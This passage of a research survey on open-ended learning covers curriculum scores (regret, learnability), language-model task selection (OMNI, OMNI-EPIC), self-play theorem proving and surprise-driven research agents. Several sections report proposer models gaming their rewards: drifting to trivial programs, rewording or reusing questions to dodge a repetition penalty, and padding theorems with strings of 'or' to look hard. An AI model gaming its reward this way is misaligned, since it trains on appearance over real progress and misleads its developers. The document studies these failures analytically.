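Wang and colleagues measured progress by counting new courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for any agent so far and that POET eventually solved. The count for the original POET levelled off after about 20,000 rounds. The new version was still finding and solving courses at 60,000 rounds, when the experiment ended after about 12 days on 750 processor cores. Direct training again failed on every course from late in a run, this time with two learning algorithms. Wang and colleagues still expect the new version to run out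 of new courses eventually, because this walker could physically cross only so many kinds of ground.

### Choosing tasks by regret or by learnability

POET's limits of 50 and 300 points suit one walker and one scoring system. Other researchers wanted a score that would identify useful environments more generally. An obvious idea is to have a teacher program design mazes and reward it when a student program does badly, but the teacher can then simply build mazes without an exit. Many later systems reward the teacher for regret instead:

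regret = best possible result − student's result.

A maze without an exit has zero regret, because nobody could have done better. A second score, learnability, uses only the student's success rate p:

learnability = p(1 − p).

The first factor is the chance that an attempt succeeds and gives the student something to learn from. The second is the room left for improvement. If the student gets 1 point for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise, the two scores compare as follows.

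| Maze | Success rate p | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable, but never yet solved | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rarely solved | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Almost mastered | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |

Learnability is highest for the maze the student solves half the time, about five times as high as for the mazes it rarely solves or has almost mastered. Regret is highest for the solvable maze that the student has not yet solved. That maze might be the most valuable one to work on, but a program needs the best possible result to identify it, which usually requires having already solved the maze.

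Programs therefore estimate regret. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) describes one method that compares the student with a second agent and another that uses the student's errors in predicting its own score. In *No Regrets* (2024), Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues examined two common estimates on 2,500 maps for a simulated robot, spread evenly from maps it never solved to maps it always solved. One estimate did not correlate with learnability and rose slightly with the success rate. The other correlated weakly with learnability but was so noisy that it often favoured maps the robot had already mastered. Much of the training was therefore wasted. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the robot, which sees only part of its surroundings, cannot predict its own results well enough for either estimate to work.

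Their alternative generates thousands of random maps, lets the agent attempt them, and keeps those with the highest p(1 − p). The agent then trains on a mixture of these and new random maps. On the robot maps, all methods had similar average success rates, but agents trained this way did better on the maps they found hardest. They also did better than agents trained with existing methods on three other sets of tasks.

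A version that used true regret did equally well, but only because the researchers had removed all the unsolvable maps. When the program could choose unsolvable maps, it chose them more often and the agent did badly. In research, nobody can list the open problems that have solutions, so regret loses most of its advantage.

Learnability also has a weakness, because it gives its highest score to guessing coin flips. Rutherford and colleagues limit the method to tasks without randomness, where each attempt either succeeds or fails. Researchers continue to use both learnability and regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects environments by the learnability score, p(1 − p), while *TRACED* (2025) tries to approximate regret more accurately.

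### Asking a language model what is interesting

Even a perfect measure of learnability would let through endless pointless tasks. A household robot could spend years arranging cutlery in slightly different patterns and learn something from each one. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue in *OMNI* that every formula for how interesting a task is fails in a similar way once a program optimizes it. They suggest using a language model to choose interesting tasks instead, because it has learned from a huge amount of text in which people write about what interests or bores them.

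The researchers first tested OMNI in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of *Minecraft*. They labelled 15 of the game's tasks, such as collecting wood, as interesting. They added 90 "boring" tasks that changed only the quantity, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. One program chose tasks by learning progress alone. OMNI also used learning progress, but first used the language model GPT-3 to pick out which tasks would be interesting next, given what the agent could already do. OMNI then cut the chance of practising the others by a factor of 1,000.

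The researchers also tested OMNI in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, and in a realistic simulated kitchen. In the kitchen, GPT-4 generated the tasks and the code to check whether the agent had completed them, while the other two methods used randomly generated tasks. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs.

| Tasks learned | Random choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
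|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting and boring | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting only | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, OMNI also learned more of the boring tasks than learning progress alone did, although it hardly practised them. An agent that has learned to collect one piece of wood can probably often collect several. The filter therefore improved the agent's general ability, not just its performance on the tasks the researchers wanted it to do well on. But the researchers had decided which tasks were interesting, and a filter that applied their classification directly did about as well as GPT-3. This shows that the language model can recognize repetition, which is much easier than recognizing an important question. The kitchen result is harder to interpret because most of the randomly generated tasks were too difficult, so GPT-4's advantage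 may have come from suggesting feasible tasks, such as picking up a knife.

### Environments written in code

OMNI's successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), also writes the environments. A language model receives descriptions of related tasks that agents have learned or failed, and proposes a new one. It writes a program that simulates the necessary objects, rewards the agent and checks for success. It then compares the task with the most similar earlier ones and discards it if it is not interestingly new. Otherwise an agent trains on it, starting with the skills of one that has solved a similar task. If the agent fails, the language model may rewrite the environment to make it easier.

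In one run, agents learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the language model rejected one as uninteresting. After agents had learned to cross one bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the system proposed a bridge with both, and an agent learned to cross that too. After an agent failed to push a box onto a moving platform, later tasks with platforms involved no pushing. A separate run produced a much wider range of tasks over 200 rounds, but the researchers skipped training and assumed that agents would succeed at every task.

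Faldor and colleagues found that the full system kept producing new, solved and interesting tasks faster than a version without the instructions about interest. But they used a language model to decide which tasks counted as interesting, which gave the full system a built-in advantage on this measure. In a study with 50 participants, people agreed with the automatic success check only 72.7% of the time. Faldor and colleagues could not find the same environments online, but they cannot rule out that the language model adapted existing ones from its training data.

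Zhang and colleagues expect Goodhart's law to apply to a language model's judgements of what is interesting. A task generator trained to maximise the model's ratings would probably find dull tasks that score highly. They propose collecting more human ratings to correct such errors, which would add further human judgement to the drive.

### Whether human interest suits a machine

Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this approach has worked in practice but doubt that it can sustain open-ended progress. People and machines learn differently and start with different knowledge, so a task that teaches a person a great deal may teach a machine nothing. For example, a child needs months of practice to learn long multiplication, but a program with a built-in calculator has nothing to gain from practising it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also point out that a language model has no special access to its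 own learning frontier, the boundary between what it can already compress and what it could learn to compress next. It has to estimate its own learning prospects from the outside, much as it would estimate another learner's.

The point about the learning frontier matters less for OMNI in Crafter than for OMNI-EPIC. In Crafter, the program measured the agent's learning progress directly, and the language model only had to filter out dull tasks. In OMNI-EPIC, the language model also has to predict what an agent could learn next from a short list of earlier successes and failures. Zhang and colleagues see an advantage in such predictions, because an agent that can already handle delicate objects may be close to learning to peel an egg even if its success rate is still zero. Every score based on success rates would favor dropping that task.

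The system's purpose determines how much the difference between people and machines matters. If developers want a machine to learn as much as possible, human interest is only a rough substitute for measuring what it learns. But the tasks that teach the machine most may be the wrong ones if the goal is to make discoveries that people value.

The experiments so far cannot settle the dispute because they involve kitchens, ball games and collecting wood, which people have written a great deal about. Herrmann and Schmidhuber are concerned with subjects where people have little basis for intuition, but they have not tested their own rule, which favours topics with recent progress, on such subjects either.

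Most newer systems still rely on language models. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) extends the approach to several agents at once, using models that can inspect images of the agents' behaviour. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes a 2025 system in which a language model proposes its own tasks and keeps notes in files, although its designers built in a separate stage for proposing tasks. The same paper notes that in PowerPlay, POET and related systems, an engineered signal or task generator still defines what counts as progress. Some recent task generators select problems whose answers a program can check, instead of judging whether the problems are interesting. Such checking is easiest in mathematics and programming.

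## Self-proposed problems in theorem proving and reasoning

In mathematics and programming, a system that invents its own problems can often check its answers without a person or a language model. A proposer writes a problem, a solver attempts it several times, and an automatic checker identifies the correct attempts. The system trains the solver on those, rewards the proposer for problems of suitable difficulty, and repeats the cycle. Researchers call this self-play because the proposer and solver usually start as copies of the same model. For mathematics, the checker is often the proof-checking language Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows logically.

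A model can write problems it can't solve. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, point out that writing a problem and checking an answer are often much easier than finding the answer. For example, a program can instantly multiply two large primes and ask for the factors, which may take years to find. A proposer can therefore challenge a solver that knows as much as it does, but it can also easily write problems that are pointlessly hard. A problem may be hard because it needs a new idea, or because the proposer has hidden something simple, as Yudkowsky's encrypting machine does, and the solver's success rate can be the same in both cases.

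### From bare axioms to trained language models

Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, built a system called Minimo that starts with only the axioms of a field, such as arithmetic or group theory, and an untrained network, with no human mathematics as training data. The program restricts the network's output to well-formed statements in a formal language, even at the start, when its conjectures are random. Minimo then learns to propose conjectures that it can prove only with difficulty, and the same training improves its search for proofs.

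Minimo also got better at proving theorems that people had written. But it made its conjectures harder mostly by making them longer. In group theory, an element multiplied by its inverse gives the identity, so a program can lengthen any equation by inserting such pairs. Each pair adds a step to the proof without introducing any new mathematics.

*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) starts from a trained language model and a collection of theorems written in Lean. Dong and Ma were inspired by mathematicians, who often propose variants of known results. Given a theorem that the solver has already proved, its proof, and a lemma used in the proof, the proposer writes a related conjecture. The system favours conjectures that the solver can only just prove, and a filter removes inelegant ones. Even so, *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that the conjectures tend to concentrate on a few topics, although the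 starting theorems are diverse.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a trained language model make all its own problems. The model writes short programs and turns them into three kinds of puzzle. The solver must work out a program's output from its input, a suitable input from its output, or the program itself from examples of both. A computer runs each program to check the puzzle, and rejects programs that break the rules of the programming language, are unsafe, or give different results when run again. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate. Liu and colleagues note that this proposer tends to drift towards trivial programs like f(x) = x.

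R-Zero, which Huang, Yu and colleagues built in 2025, also starts from a trained language model without any problems, but it writes ordinary mathematics questions that no program can check. It relies on a vote instead. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, explain that the solver answers each question several times, and the proposer's reward is

r = min(s, 1 − s) − repetition penalty,

where s is the share of answers that agree with the most common one. If five of ten answers are "12" and the rest differ, s is 0.5 and the first term reaches its maximum of 0.5. If nine answers agree, it is only 0.1. Like the learnability score p(1 − p), the formula favours questions at the edge of the solver's ability. The solver then trains on the most common answer as if it were correct, so it may learn its own mistakes. An ambiguous question can also earn the full reward if half the answers follow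 one reading and half the other.

| System | What it starts from | What earns the proposer a reward | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimo | Axioms and an untrained network | Conjectures it can prove with difficulty | Proof checker |
| STP | A language model and theorems in Lean | Conjectures the solver can only just prove | Lean |
| Absolute Zero | A language model | Programming puzzles, scored by the solver's success rate | Running the program |
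| R-Zero | A language model | Questions on which about half the solver's answers agree | Majority vote |

Li and colleagues compared several systems on seven mathematics tests written by people. A model with 4 billion parameters averaged 42.6% before any self-play, 46.4% with Absolute Zero and 49.1% with R-Zero. Self-play therefore helped the model with problems it had not invented, although Absolute Zero's training puzzles were not mathematics questions. But the language model had already learned from a huge amount of human writing. Of these four systems, only Minimo did not learn from human writing, and people still chose its axioms.

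### The same question in different words

R-Zero reached its score of 49.1% after three rounds of self-play. After five rounds, the score had fallen to 42.9%, almost exactly its starting level. A model twice the size declined much less, from a peak of about 55% to 53.1%, and stayed above its original 49.2%.

Li and colleagues blame R-Zero's repetition penalty, which compares only the wording of questions, and only within the current batch. A proposer can avoid the penalty by reusing questions from an earlier round. It can also turn a puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits into one about cars and their wheels, which needs the same calculation. During training, the penalty fell even though the questions became more alike. GPT-4o judged 71% of new questions equivalent to an earlier one at first, and 84% later.

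Their own system, R-Diverse, makes two changes. It keeps a memory of all earlier questions that were neither too easy nor too hard. It also translates each question into a short Python program with neutral variable names, and compares the programs instead of the words, so the rabbits and the cars look nearly identical. The penalty for resembling the past is

0.5 × (similarity to the nearest earlier question − 0.5) + 0.5 × (average similarity to all earlier questions − 0.25),

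where a negative bracket counts as zero. Suppose a new question has a similarity of 0.9 to its nearest predecessor and 0.35 to the average one. Its penalty is 0.25, so it loses half of the reward it could earn for perfect difficulty.

With these changes, the smaller model improved in each of five rounds and reached 52.6%. It reached 49.6% without the memory penalty and 50.5% without the comparison of programs, so both helped. The larger model reached 56.5%, but its score on one of the seven tests, the 2025 AIME competition, fell from 16.7% before any self-play to 12.2%. The share of questions that repeated earlier ones fell from 59% to 53%, which is an improvement on R-Zero but still more than half.

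The Python program is a behaviour descriptor, and like the descriptors in novelty search it reflects a human decision about what counts as different. Li and colleagues chose differences in solution procedure, which suits calculation, but they acknowledge that this may not suit subjects that are hard to express as code.

*OCNR* similarly argues that a proposer gradually narrows to a small set of familiar problems. It trains a detector to recognise earlier training problems and rewards problems the detector does not recognise. However, neither system directly penalises contrived problems, so a proposer can keep inventing new contrived ones.

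### Targets and a guide

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran self-play for much longer than earlier work had and found that contrived problems eventually dominated. Its remedy, Self-Guided Self-Play, gives the system a fixed list of theorems to prove and adds a third model, the guide, which rates each proposed problem.

The list contains 3,323 theorems in Lean, ranging from school to undergraduate mathematics. An automatic translator produced them from problems written by people. The researchers removed easy theorems and as many false ones as they could find. The solver, proposer and guide all began as the same 7-billion-parameter model, which other researchers had trained to write Lean proofs.

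In each round, the solver tries every target eight times. For each target that it has never proved, the proposer writes one simpler, related theorem, and the solver tries that eight times too. Lean checks all the proofs. The solver trains on the correct ones, leaving out theorems it proves more than half the time. The proposer's reward is

reward = solve-rate score × guide score.

The solve-rate score is 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate on the proposed theorem. It drops to zero if the solver never succeeds, or if s is among the highest 30% in that round. The guide rates the theorem's relevance to the target from 0 to 5 and the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and gives 1 point for redundancy if the theorem includes assumptions it does not need. The guide score is then

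max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)),

except that a complexity of 3 or 4 makes it zero. The table applies these formulas to three invented theorems, none of which has an unnecessary assumption.

| Proposed theorem | Solved | Solve-rate score | Guide score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple and directly useful (relevance 4, complexity 0) | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 7 | 5.25 |
| Simple but unrelated (relevance 1, complexity 0) | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 4 | 3 |
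| Related, but with a tangled conclusion (relevance 3, complexity 4) | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |

Because the system multiplies the two scores, a proposer cannot make up for a tangled conclusion by making the theorem harder. A tidy theorem unrelated to the target can still earn more than half as much as a useful one.

After 200 rounds, the small model had proved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter model of the same family did in four attempts at each. Bailey and colleagues also compared self-play with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the solver practised only on the targets. Self-play proved nearly 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved, but it used about 8 million attempts rather than about 4 million. It proved some of these theorems early in the run, so the extra attempts are unlikely to explain the whole difference. It also overtook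 Dong and Ma's STP on the same targets after about a million attempts.

To estimate where each method would end up, the researchers fitted the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

to the share of targets proved after C attempts. R₀ is the share at the start, M is the number of attempts at which the curve is halfway up, B controls how steeply it rises, and A is the ceiling it approaches. Self-Guided Self-Play had a ceiling about 7% higher than ordinary reinforcement learning. They then removed parts of the system to see which of them mattered.

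| Version | Proposer sees targets | Guide | Proposer keeps learning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ceiling of 67.1% |
| No guide | Yes | No | Yes | Ceiling of 65.5% |
| Fixed proposer | Yes | No | No | Worse than no guide, better than ordinary reinforcement learning |
| No targets | No | No | Yes | No better than ordinary reinforcement learning |

Removing the targets hurt performance far more than removing the guide. The version without targets also had no guide, so it should be compared with the version that lost only its guide, which clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning. Without targets, the proposer wrote many theorems that were difficult for the solver, but they did not help the solver prove any more of the list. Instructing the proposer to write "interesting and mathematically meaningful" theorems was evidently not enough.

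The guide's own contribution is less certain because, although the system with a guide was ahead throughout training, the two ceilings differ by only 1.6 percentage points. When the researchers fitted the curve to random halves of the data, the ceiling varied by about 1.1%, and leaving out the last 30% of the run lowered it by 1.6%.

Keeping the proposer fixed failed for a different reason. The solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the proposer could write, and had less and less to practise on. The solver can also stop the proposer from improving. This happened with another learning method, when the solver's attempts at any given theorem became almost identical, so it either always succeeded or always failed. The proposer gets no reward in either case.

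### Strings of "or"

Without the guide, the proposer began to write many more solvable theorems after about 4 million attempts, yet the solver proved fewer targets than it did with the guide. The share of theorems ending in strings of alternatives joined by "or" rose above 80%, compared with under 10% in the target list, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of those in the list.

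A statement of the form "A or B or C" is true if any of its parts is true. The solver therefore has to find a part it can prove, and extra parts can make that search harder without adding any mathematics. These theorems are the kind of self-generated puzzle that critics of learning-based rewards had feared. They received a high solve-rate score because the solver sometimes succeeded and often failed, but solving them did not help with much else.

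With the guide, the proposer's theorems stayed about as short as the targets and had about as few alternatives. For one target about the sides of a triangle, the proposer wrote a version that assumed an order for the side lengths, which was useful because a proof of the target can treat each possible order separately. Without the guide, the proposer wrote a long string of alternatives for the same target.

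The researchers had designed the guide to prevent this. They ran a long trial, read the theorems that the proposer wrote, looked for flaws, and instructed the guide to penalize them. The rubric gives a score of zero to a conclusion made of many unrelated alternatives, so it is no surprise that such conclusions stayed rare. The system applies the rubric without human help, but people wrote it after seeing what had gone wrong. A proposer might find another form of contrived difficulty that the rubric does not cover, and people would then have to add another rule.

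Bailey and colleagues think a fixed guide will probably not be enough for the hardest problems, since the kind of theorem that helps may change as the solver improves. They suggest training the guide on experience, for example by rating proposed theorems highly if a proof of their target soon followed. There is some tentative evidence in their data that this could work, since the solver trained on more of the theorems proposed for a target as it got closer to proving that target. But this could also happen because a solver that is improving in one area finds everything in that area easier.

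### A map of theorems

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, approach the same problem mathematically. They treat all theorems as points in a graph and link two theorems if every solver of a given type would succeed about as often on one as on the other. For example, suppose the problem is to find the exponent a for which gᵃ = h. Multiplying h by g raises the answer by one, so a capable solver that can do the original problem can probably do the new one too, and the two are linked.

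In their basic model, a solver trains on theorems with known proofs. The proposer then picks a random neighbour of each one. Since neighbours are about equally hard, the solver has a fair chance of proving the new theorem within a few attempts, and the checker confirms the proof. The new theorems become the training set for the next round.

Chen and Li prove that the number of theorems the solver can prove grows exponentially if the map is well connected, meaning that a fixed share of the links from any finite collection of theorems leads out of it. If that share is at least 1/κ and the solver fails on a fraction ε of its training theorems, the guaranteed number grows in each round by a factor of

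((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))².

If at least half the links lead out (κ = 2) and the solver fails on 5% of its training theorems, the factor is about 1.18, so the guaranteed number grows about fivefold in ten rounds.

The new theorems might all be slightly longer sums, so this is less impressive than it sounds. Chen and Li cite the contrived conjectures from Minimo and STP as a reason to measure diversity as well. They count the theorems within τ steps of at least one theorem the solver can prove, where τ is a small number that the designer chooses. A solver that can prove six theorems in one region of the map has fewer others within τ steps than a solver whose six theorems are spread over two regions.

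Counting these theorems directly is impractical, so the proposer tries to increase a related quantity,

diversity = 1 / Σ (q(x)² / π(x)).

Here q(x) is the chance of ending at theorem x after picking one of the proposed theorems and taking τ random steps, and π(x) is the share of time that an endless random walk would spend at x. Suppose there are 100 theorems in ten equal clusters, and the random steps spread evenly within a cluster but never leave it. The diversity is 0.1 if all the proposed theorems come from one cluster, 0.5 if they come equally from five, and 1 if they come equally from all ten.

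A random proposer tends to get stuck in large clusters. If each theorem has links to 999 others in its own cluster and to 5 outside it, a random step leaves the cluster only 0.5% of the time. Chen and Li design a proposer that looks ahead and prefers neighbours with different surroundings. On a regular map of this kind, their proposer would leave the cluster about 83% of the time.

They have no experiments showing that real mathematics looks like such a map. A program using the method also needs a way to list a theorem's neighbours. A harder problem is that the measure scores equally large clusters the same, whatever they contain. It would move a proposer out of a cluster of long "or" statements, but perhaps into another that is just as contrived. The links reflect only how hard theorems are for a class of solvers, not which theorems mathematicians would want.

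### Measuring what is left to learn

Liu and colleagues argue that self-play stalls because the proposer's problems stop containing anything new that the solver can learn. They estimate this learnable information by training a model on the problems and their solutions and adding up, for every piece of text,

error when the model first saw it − error after training.

In the earlier example of the two screens, the errors on the repeating pattern add up to 5.5 bits over ten looks. A fully trained model would still make an error of 0.1 bits on each look, or 1 bit in total, so the pattern contains 4.5 bits of learnable information, while the coin flips contain none. The measure is closely related to compression progress, but it accounts for how much a model of limited size can learn.

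In a small experiment that followed the design of Absolute Zero, the learnable information in the proposed puzzles fluctuated sharply from round to round instead of growing, the solver got worse, and the puzzles became repetitive. Puzzles that asked for a program contained much more learnable information than those that asked for an input or an output. The measured amount rose with the size of the solver up to a point and then fell, perhaps because the largest solvers could memorize the answers. The same set of puzzles can therefore score high or low depending on which model is used to measure it.

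Liu and colleagues propose enlarging the solver as it learns, using its progress to improve the proposer and checker, and having the system seek outside information on whatever the solver gets wrong. If that information comes from human-written documents, it brings human choices back into the system. Liu and colleagues concede that their measure is new and not yet widely tested, and that learnable structure may not be useful for any task. A proposer could presumably score well by filling its puzzles with arbitrary but regular patterns, since each new pattern would give the solver something to learn.

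### Human targets or a better score

These results may mean that self-play needs problems from people to give it direction. The best evidence is the experiment by Bailey and colleagues, in which only a proposer with access to the targets helped the solver. Minimo, which also had no targets, made its conjectures longer but not deeper.

But Bailey and colleagues judged every version by how many of the 3,323 targets it proved. This put a proposer that could not see the targets at a disadvantage, though it might have taught the solver mathematics that the targets do not cover. Minimo and R-Diverse both got better at human-written problems without training on any, so useful learning does not always require targets.

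The other reading is that the proposers were scored badly, and that a better score could replace the targets. R-Diverse supports this, since it kept improving after R-Zero had begun to decline, and it differs from R-Zero mainly in how it measures and remembers repetition. But its evidence covers only five rounds. In the experiment without a guide, the flood of "or" statements began only after millions of attempts, so a much longer run of R-Diverse might also go wrong.

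In *Learning the intrinsic value of theorems*, Vallander (2026) tests whether neural networks can learn to estimate how useful a theorem is for deriving other theorems. A program generates the theorems by random deduction from a set of axioms, so the study needs no human problems. Usefulness comes closer to what mathematicians value than difficulty or novelty does. But every theorem is useful for deriving something, so Vallander counts only derivations of sufficiently "beautiful" theorems, and first had to define what that means.

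The guide combines the two approaches. A machine calculates the score, but up to five of the eight possible points are for relevance to a target, and people supply the targets. Bailey and colleagues did not test whether a guide that rated only a theorem's simplicity and clarity would be enough to keep a proposer away from contrived problems.

They also did not test targets written by a machine. A proposer might work just as well with a fixed list of hard theorems from another program. If so, it needs a distant goal, but not necessarily a human one. The hard part would then be getting the other program to choose worthwhile theorems. If it chose theorems only because no solver could yet prove them, it could fill the list with long statements joined by "or", and the proposer would learn to write stepping stones towards those.

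## Surprise and curiosity in language-model research agents

A proof checker can confirm that a solver has proved an invented theorem, but most questions about the world have no such checker. Answering them requires finding data, choosing an analysis and judging the result. Research agents built on language models now do much of this work, and a few also choose the questions. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose reward is Bayesian surprise, the distance between a language model's stated beliefs before and after a result.

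A user gives AutoDiscovery a dataset, describes its contents and says how many hypotheses to test, but doesn't supply a research question. A language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, proposes an analysis and writes a hypothesis that predicts the outcome. It then writes a Python program to test the hypothesis, with up to six attempts to make the program work, and reviews the result. Each "experiment" is a statistical analysis of existing data. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with hurricane records. One hypothesis is that stronger winds go with more property damage, and another is that the femininity of a hurricane's name predicts the damage.

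### Thirty yes-or-no answers as a belief

To measure belief, the system asks the model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true without showing it the results, and 30 times with them. The answers vary because a language model's output is partly random. The system turns them into a Beta distribution, a curve over all probabilities from 0 to 1 that depends on two numbers. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a + b), and it gets narrower as a and b grow. If the model answers "true" k times before the results and m times after, then

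prior = Beta(1 + k, 1 + (30 − k))

posterior = Beta(1 + k + m, 1 + (30 − k) + (30 − m)).

Suppose the model answers "true" 21 times before the results and 3 times after. The prior is Beta(22, 10), with a mean of 0.69, and the posterior is Beta(25, 37), with a mean of 0.40. The mean has crossed one half, so the system counts a surprise and gives a reward of 1. If the mean had stayed above one half, the reward would have been 0.

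| "True" before | "True" after | Mean before | Mean after | Surprise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 0.69 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 16 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 0.53 | 0.48 | Yes |
| 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 0.97 | 0.52 | No |

The formula counts the second row as a surprise, where the model's answers hardly changed, but not the third, where they reversed almost completely. It gives the result exactly as much weight as everything the model knew before, so when the model starts out unanimous, the result counts as a surprise only if the model becomes unanimous the other way. Rewards are therefore easiest to get from hypotheses on which the model was nearly undecided.

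In February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues replaced this all-or-nothing reward with one that grows with the change in the mean. They also replaced the yes-or-no question with five options, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", because a model that leans only moderately towards a hypothesis may answer "true" nearly every time. Users can now set the weight of a result.

The researchers kept the explicit update because the model revised its beliefs badly without it. GPT-4o initially gave a belief of 0.96 that health strongly predicts lifespan. After receiving 25 facts in favour and 25 against, it gave 0.51, as if it had started with no prior belief. The Beta formula gave 0.74.

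The system arranges its hypotheses in a tree, in which each new one follows up an earlier one. To decide where to continue, it gives each branch the score

surprises / visits + C × √(2 ln(visits to parent) / visits),

where C sets how strongly the search favours neglected branches. Let C be 1 and the parent have 20 visits. A branch with 4 surprises in 10 visits scores 0.40 + 0.77 = 1.17. A branch with no surprises in 2 visits scores 1.73, so the search tries that one again first. The model then reads all the earlier experiments on the chosen branch and writes a new hypothesis.

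### More surprise, but no more interest

The researchers ran AutoDiscovery on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with a budget of 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5 to 29% more surprises than simpler search methods using the same reward, and did best on 17 of the datasets. The benefit of its tree search depends on the model. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, a greedy search that always followed the most rewarding branch did equally well.

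These counts measure only what surprised the language model. To compare them with human judgments, the researchers had people rate more than 500 hypotheses from four datasets, with three people rating each one. Some hypotheses came from the usual system, and others from versions that rewarded a hypothesis when the model simply said it was surprising, interesting or useful.

| Reward for the search | Surprising to people | Human rating of interest | Human rating of utility |
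|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 67% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model says "surprising" | 11% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model says "interesting" | 15% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model says "useful" | 21% | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Measuring a change in belief works better than asking a model whether it is surprised. The share was 62% even among the raters most familiar with the subject. Agarwal and colleagues call the raters domain experts, but recruited them through an online panel. They required only a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics, computing, engineering or natural science, so an engineer could have rated hypotheses about economics. The median rater took about 20 minutes for 20 hypotheses.

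Rewarding Bayesian surprise more than tripled the share of hypotheses that surprised people, yet people found those hypotheses no more interesting or useful than the others. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and utility are too vague to guide a search. Alternatively, surprise may have little to do with whether an answer is worth having. The study can't distinguish these explanations, partly because a rater who spends a minute on each hypothesis may give nearly all of them a good mark. All four versions also used the same instruction to think of a "creative and interesting" experiment, so the hypotheses may have been about equally interesting before any reward had an effect.

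People can sometimes agree on which research is better. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and estimates that researchers agree with the benchmark's preferred proposal 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic looked for pairs on which people agree, so agreement on ordinary pairs is probably lower, but the result is still evidence against dismissing human judgement as too vague.

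Surprises can also come from chance. Suppose 400 of the 500 hypotheses are false, and each test has a 5% chance of supporting a false one. About 20 false hypotheses will then pass, and any that the model had doubted may count as surprises. The reward for surprise also sends the search back to the branches that produced them. The hurricane example shows the danger. A 2014 study linked feminine hurricane names to more deaths, but researchers have disputed it, and the result depends heavily on how one analyses the data. In AutoDiscovery's runs, more surprises came from hypotheses the model had believed and the data did not support than from ones it had doubted and the data supported. Some of the unsupported hypotheses may describe real effects that a small dataset could not reveal. Annotators judged about 98% of 175 sampled experiments valid and faithfully programmed, but that does not show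 whether the findings would hold in new data.

Nobody gives AutoDiscovery a question, but people choose its data. The researchers picked datasets partly for their links to leading publications. A table of hurricanes includes the femininity of their names only because somebody suspected that names matter. The instruction to be interesting adds a second human standard, much like OMNI's filter for dull tasks. *AutoDS* (Majumder and Agarwal, 2025) describes, in a later update, a hosted version where scientists upload their own data and set the budget. This suits scientists who want to find unexpected patterns in data they already care about, a more modest aim than research without human goals.

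### Surprises that earlier findings already implied

The original AutoDiscovery system asks for the model's prior belief without taking earlier discoveries into account. Suppose it makes the surprising finding that feminine storm names are associated with more damage. It can then test the same claim for storms in Florida, for storms since 1980 and for the strongest storms. The model's prior belief in each claim is still low, so each can earn another reward. A consistent Bayesian program's expected total information gain can't exceed its initial uncertainty, but this limit doesn't apply to AutoDiscovery because its priors ignore what it has already found.

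Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, measured how often this happens. They asked experts to judge 50 hypotheses in neuroscience and 50 in social science, and showed them the five most similar earlier hypotheses with their results. The experts judged that earlier findings substantially implied 13 of the 44 surprises in neuroscience (29.5%) and 8 of the 32 in social science (25%). These samples are small, but the raters knew the fields much better than the first study required its raters to.

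The researchers then let the language model GPT-5-mini read earlier findings before stating its prior. Without these findings, a run of 200 hypotheses contained 85 surprises on average, which they now defined as a change in belief of at least 0.3. When the model first read the 25 most similar findings, about 46 surprises disappeared and about 14 new ones appeared, so the total fell by 32, or about 37.5%. The new ones appeared because earlier findings had moved the model's belief away from what the test later showed. Some of them may be the most valuable surprises, since they contradict what the system had learned, but others may just mean that the model drew the wrong lesson from its reading. Showing the model every earlier finding worked slightly less well than showing it 25, and used over eight times as much text.

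The obvious repair is to reward only surprises that remain after the model has read the earlier findings. On its own, this made almost no difference to how many such surprises the system found. After choosing a branch, it still picked at random among the hypotheses the model had written for that branch. Agarwal and colleagues therefore changed that choice in three ways:

- The system discards a hypothesis if reading earlier findings moves the model's belief in it by more than 0.2, since those findings probably give away the answer.
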